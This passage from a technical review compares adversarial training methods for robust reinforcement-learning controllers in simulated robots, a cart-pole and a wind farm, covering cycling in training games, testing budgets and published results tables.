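A tester who used only PPO would have judged the Walker2d controller to be robust. Learned adversaries can also miss attacks that simpler methods find. For one Half-Cheetah controller, an attack that followed the gradient of a critic network at each step cut the return to 1,823, while the best learned adversary cut it only to 2,052.

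Thorough testing takes a lot of computation. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports about 8,292 CPU-hours per task to test six methods against learned adversaries, or almost 25,000 for its three main tasks. For comparison, Vinitsky and colleagues estimate about 22,000 CPU-hours for tuning and training all their main controllers on three robots. The 2026 paper also used the full set of learned attacks to choose each method's settings, which makes the final scores somewhat optimistic, especially for methods with many settings to choose from.

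### Held-out dynamics

The tester can instead change the simulator and leave out the adversary. This takes little computation and resembles ordinary use, but it covers only the changes the tester thought of. The ranking of methods can also depend on which changes the tester chose.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart, with 20 seeds per method. They then applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses of the pole and cart. The figures are average costs, so lower is better:

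| Training | No change | Force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomization of masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Noisy-action game | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |

Domain randomization performed best when the masses changed and worst under the outside force. Its training had covered the full range of test masses but no outside forces. Even the force test doesn't measure the worst case, as Lee and Lee note, because nobody optimized the force against the controller.

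### Games in which training can cycle

A single finished controller can be overfitted, but cycling occurs across the sequence of controllers that training produces. Training can also overfit without cycling, for example when gradient steps stall at u = −1 and w = +1.

Lloyd Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gives an example in which fictitious play, where each player responds to the other's average past play, never settles down. Two players each name 1, 2 or 3. The first gets a point for matching the second, and the second gets a point for naming the number after the first player's, with 1 following 3. If both start at 1, the second player moves to 2, the first eventually follows, the second moves on to 3, and so on.

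Each new choice has to outweigh a longer history, so the laps get longer. In the long run, each takes about ten times as long as the one before:

$$\lambda^3=\lambda^2+1,\qquad \lambda\approx1.466,\qquad \lambda^6\approx9.9,$$

where λ is the growth from one change of play to the next, and a lap has six changes. The players' average choices keep swinging and never approach the equilibrium, in which each number has probability 1/3.

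Shapley's example isn't zero-sum, because the players earn a combined one point in every round as they cycle but average a combined 2/3 at the equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages in fictitious play converge to an equilibrium in finite zero-sum games, so Shapley's example is not a reason to avoid training a controller against the average of past adversaries. Responding only to the latest opponent is much riskier, because it leads to cycling even in ordinary rock-paper-scissors and in the wind example.

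Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separate the part of a game that can cause cycles from the part that rewards general skill. Let φ(v, w) be the payoff when strategy v meets strategy w, and let f(v) be v's average payoff against all strategies. Then

$$\varphi(v,w)=\underbrace{f(v)-f(w)}_{\text{skill}}+\underbrace{c(v,w)}_{\text{cyclic part}}.$$

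If the cyclic part is zero, beating the latest opponent always means having a higher rating f, so self-play makes progress. In rock-paper-scissors every rating is zero and only the cyclic part remains, so beating the latest opponent just moves the player around the loop.

A similar calculation works for a table of controllers and adversaries, although the two sides have different roles. In the wind example, u = −1, 0 and +1 have average costs of 2, 1 and 2 against the two full winds, so u = 0 has the highest skill. Subtracting these averages leaves −2 and +2 for u = −1, the reverse for u = +1, and zero for u = 0. A large remainder shows that cycles are possible, but training may not follow one.

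*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that many games have a common shape. If height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in loops, the game is wide in the middle and narrow at the top. Training against a population that covers all the strategies at one level can raise a learner above that level, while a smaller population may leave it cycling among strategies. This suggests that a controller needs the most varied opponents midway through training. Vinitsky and colleagues ask whether robust-control games have this shape but don't test it.

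### What a cycle looks like in a training log

Suppose the wind and the controller take turns to make best responses in the wind example, and the experimenter saves both after each round. Playing every saved controller against every saved wind gives these costs:

| | Wind 1 (+1) | Wind 2 (−1) | Wind 3 (+1) | Wind 4 (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 (−1) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Controller 2 (+1) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
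| Controller 3 (−1) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Controller 4 (+1) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The diagonal is all zeros, so training would look flawless in a log that records the cost only at the end of each controller's turn. A log that also records it after the wind's turns would show the cost jumping between 0 and 4. But jumps alone don't prove a cycle, because the cost also rises on the adversary's turn and falls on the controller's in healthy training.

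The entries below the diagonal, which give each controller's cost against earlier winds, show whether training is cycling. If training makes steady progress, these costs stay low. If a controller forgets an old wind for good, the cost against that wind rises and stays high. In a cycle, it rises and falls repeatedly. The experimenter also has to save policies often enough to detect a cycle. Saving only every second round would keep controllers 1 and 3, which are identical, so training would appear to have converged.

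Summary statistics can't replace such a table. For example, Wu and colleagues measure stability by the average drop in performance between checks, but either a cycle or noise can make that drop large.

### Evidence of cycling in control

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct measurement in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*. They trained a controller to steer two turbines in a simulated wind farm while an adversary falsified their sensor readings. Turning the front turbine slightly out of the wind can move its wake away from the rear one and raise total power. The controller's reward is the gain in power over a baseline that doesn't steer.

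The experiment compared three ways of training. In the *arms race*, each new controller trains only against the latest adversary. In the *pool*, each new controller trains against all earlier adversaries and ordinary random sensor errors, each with equal probability. In *self-play*, one controller and one adversary learn at the same time. Controllers from all stages of training then played against adversaries from all stages.

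In the arms race, performance with accurate sensors fell to its lowest point in generation 4 and rose again after generation 6. The generation 6 controller had also lost its ability to handle random sensor errors, and the generation 9 controller again did badly with accurate sensors. In both the arms race and the pool, later adversaries did less damage to a fixed expert controller than the first one did. Quick and colleagues think none of the three training methods is likely ever to converge.

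A cycle would produce this repeated forgetting and relearning, but a few rises and falls don't establish a regular cycle. Quick and colleagues also report large variation between random seeds and expect other seeds to give different results.

The arms race produced the most robust controller, which still made 7.9% more power than the baseline in its worst match. The pool did worse, although its controllers also trained for 250,000 steps per generation. One possible reason is that by the tenth generation, the newest adversary appears in only about a tenth of the episodes. One weakness of the comparison is that, for each method, the experimenters picked the controller with the best average result against the saved adversaries, then tested it against the strongest of those instead of training a new adversary against it.

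Lanier and colleagues also saw policies cycle in the small grid world where they tested FARR. The evidence of cycling is weaker for walking robots. Vinitsky and colleagues demonstrate overfitting but don't report cycles, and the 2026 oscillation theorem concerns a game built to show that cycles can happen.

### What counts as an equal budget?

When an adversary trains in separate episodes, as in RARL, only part of the simulated experience goes to the controller. With RAP, the controller learns from every episode, and each adversary learns from only some of them. A designer with a fixed amount of simulation cares about total steps, but a test of whether a larger population is better in itself should train every adversary for equally long, as Czempin and Gleave did. Both comparisons should also count the extra episodes that ROLAH uses to rank its adversaries and that PSRO uses to fill its payoff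 table.

The main comparisons differ widely on these points:

| Study | Training steps | Newly trained adversary in the test? | Several adversaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues | About 70 million for every method | No | Yes |
| Quick and colleagues | 250,000 per generation | No | Yes, in the pool |
| *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* | Up to 500,000 per player | Yes | No |
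| *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* | 0.5 to 20 million, depending on method and robot | Yes | No |
| Lee and Lee | 100,000 for every method | No | No |

Tuning is also part of the budget. Vinitsky and colleagues tried six combinations of settings for each method on Hopper and Half-Cheetah, and chose among them using their mass and friction grid. This treats the methods equally, but they tuned with a single random seed, so a lucky run could have decided which settings they chose. That seed was also one of the ten in the final results, which makes the results slightly optimistic.

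### Strong methods with one adversary or none

Some recent methods change how the adversary behaves instead of adding more adversaries. QARL makes its adversary less random as the controller improves. The adversary network takes as input a temperature that controls this randomness, and training samples several temperatures at a time. One network can therefore act as opponents of different strengths, though nothing ensures that their disturbances differ in kind. Reddi and colleagues report that QARL, their method, outperforms RARL and other recent methods in overall performance and robustness.

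A later comparison found less of an advantage. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, every method trained for 200 rounds with five seeds, and each finished controller then faced a newly trained adversary. RACER, the paper's own method, builds on QARL. It discourages the adversary from attacking when the robot is already close to falling, and it penalizes disagreement between the controller's two critics. The average returns were:

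| Task | RARL | MixedNE-LD | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker run | 257.7 | 233.3 | 253.5 | 299.9 |
| Hopper stand | 153.4 | 135.0 | 145.3 | 190.1 |
| Cheetah run | 268.1 | 227.4 | 292.9 | 310.1 |
| Cartpole balance | 497.8 | 238.0 | 498.3 | 498.5 |

QARL scored higher than RARL on two tasks and lower on the other two. RACER scored highest on all four, but its lead over QARL was at most about 1.6 standard errors. MixedNE-LD's low scores are hard to interpret because its adversary acted through the controller's own motors, while the RARL and QARL adversaries pushed on the body. The Walker and Cheetah scores for MixedNE-LD and RARL match those in Wu and colleagues' comparison, so they don't independently confirm it.

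Other methods avoid training the adversary on separate episodes. The one in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* uses the fact that in a zero-sum game, the adversary's value is the negative of the controller's. The controller's critic can therefore also show which false observations would do the most harm. Given a true state s, the adversary should produce the false observation s̃ with probability

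$$\nu(\tilde s\mid s)\propto p(\tilde s\mid s)\,e^{-V(s,\tilde s)/\alpha},$$

where p is the distribution before the attack, V is the value when the controller sees s̃, and α is the temperature. A network learns to imitate this distribution from experience the controller has already collected.

The table compares one version of this method with two that alternate between the controller and a learned adversary. It gives the number of simulated steps and the lowest return under eight attacks, for the median training run:

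| Robot | Alternating, PPO controller | Alternating, SAC controller | Adversary from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 10 million: 3,504 | 6 million: 1,823 | 1 million: 3,584 |
| Hopper | 10 million: 1,806 | 5.5 million: 3,198 | 0.5 million: 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 10 million: 2,359 | 6.5 million: 1,343 | 1.5 million: 4,981 |
| Ant | 20 million: 2,408 | 13 million: −354 | 3 million: 2,757 |

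The critic-based method beat the alternating PPO method on every robot, using at most about a seventh of the steps. It needed fewer steps partly because it uses SAC, which reuses old experience. But the alternating SAC method also used more steps than the critic-based method, and it did worse on three of the four robots. Simpler defences sometimes did better still. On Walker2d, penalizing strong reactions to small changes in observations scored 5,180 after 1.5 million steps.

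*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* applies a similar idea to disturbed actions. Its extra critic estimates the return if an adversary shifts every later action as harmfully as it can within a limit. Under the strongest attack, the resulting Ant controllers scored 2,853, compared with 719 for ordinary training with the same algorithm, TD3, and 56 for the better of Tessler and colleagues' two methods. On Hopper and Walker2d, the new method led Tessler and colleagues' by only about 100 points. The attack also used the same kind of critic as the new method's training, which may have favoured the new method.

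Lee and Lee keep a learned adversary but divide the cost it causes by the square of its force, so the adversary gains from pushing harder only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force. With two linked poles on a cart and a constant force of 4, their controllers let the poles fall in 8% of episodes, compared with at least 54% for the main competing methods. Their controllers also did better in eight of nine mass combinations. In the ninth, with a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, their cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic variant. With a single pole, their method had no clear advantage.

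None of these comparisons with strong single-adversary methods includes a population. RAP, ROLAH and GRAD beat single-adversary methods in many of their own tests, but these were mostly older alternating methods, and GRAD often trained for longer than the methods it was compared with. No published study seems to have compared them with QARL or the critic-based methods using the same total amount of simulation and newly trained adversaries. The closest equal-step comparison is on the wind farm, where training against the latest adversary beat training against the pool.
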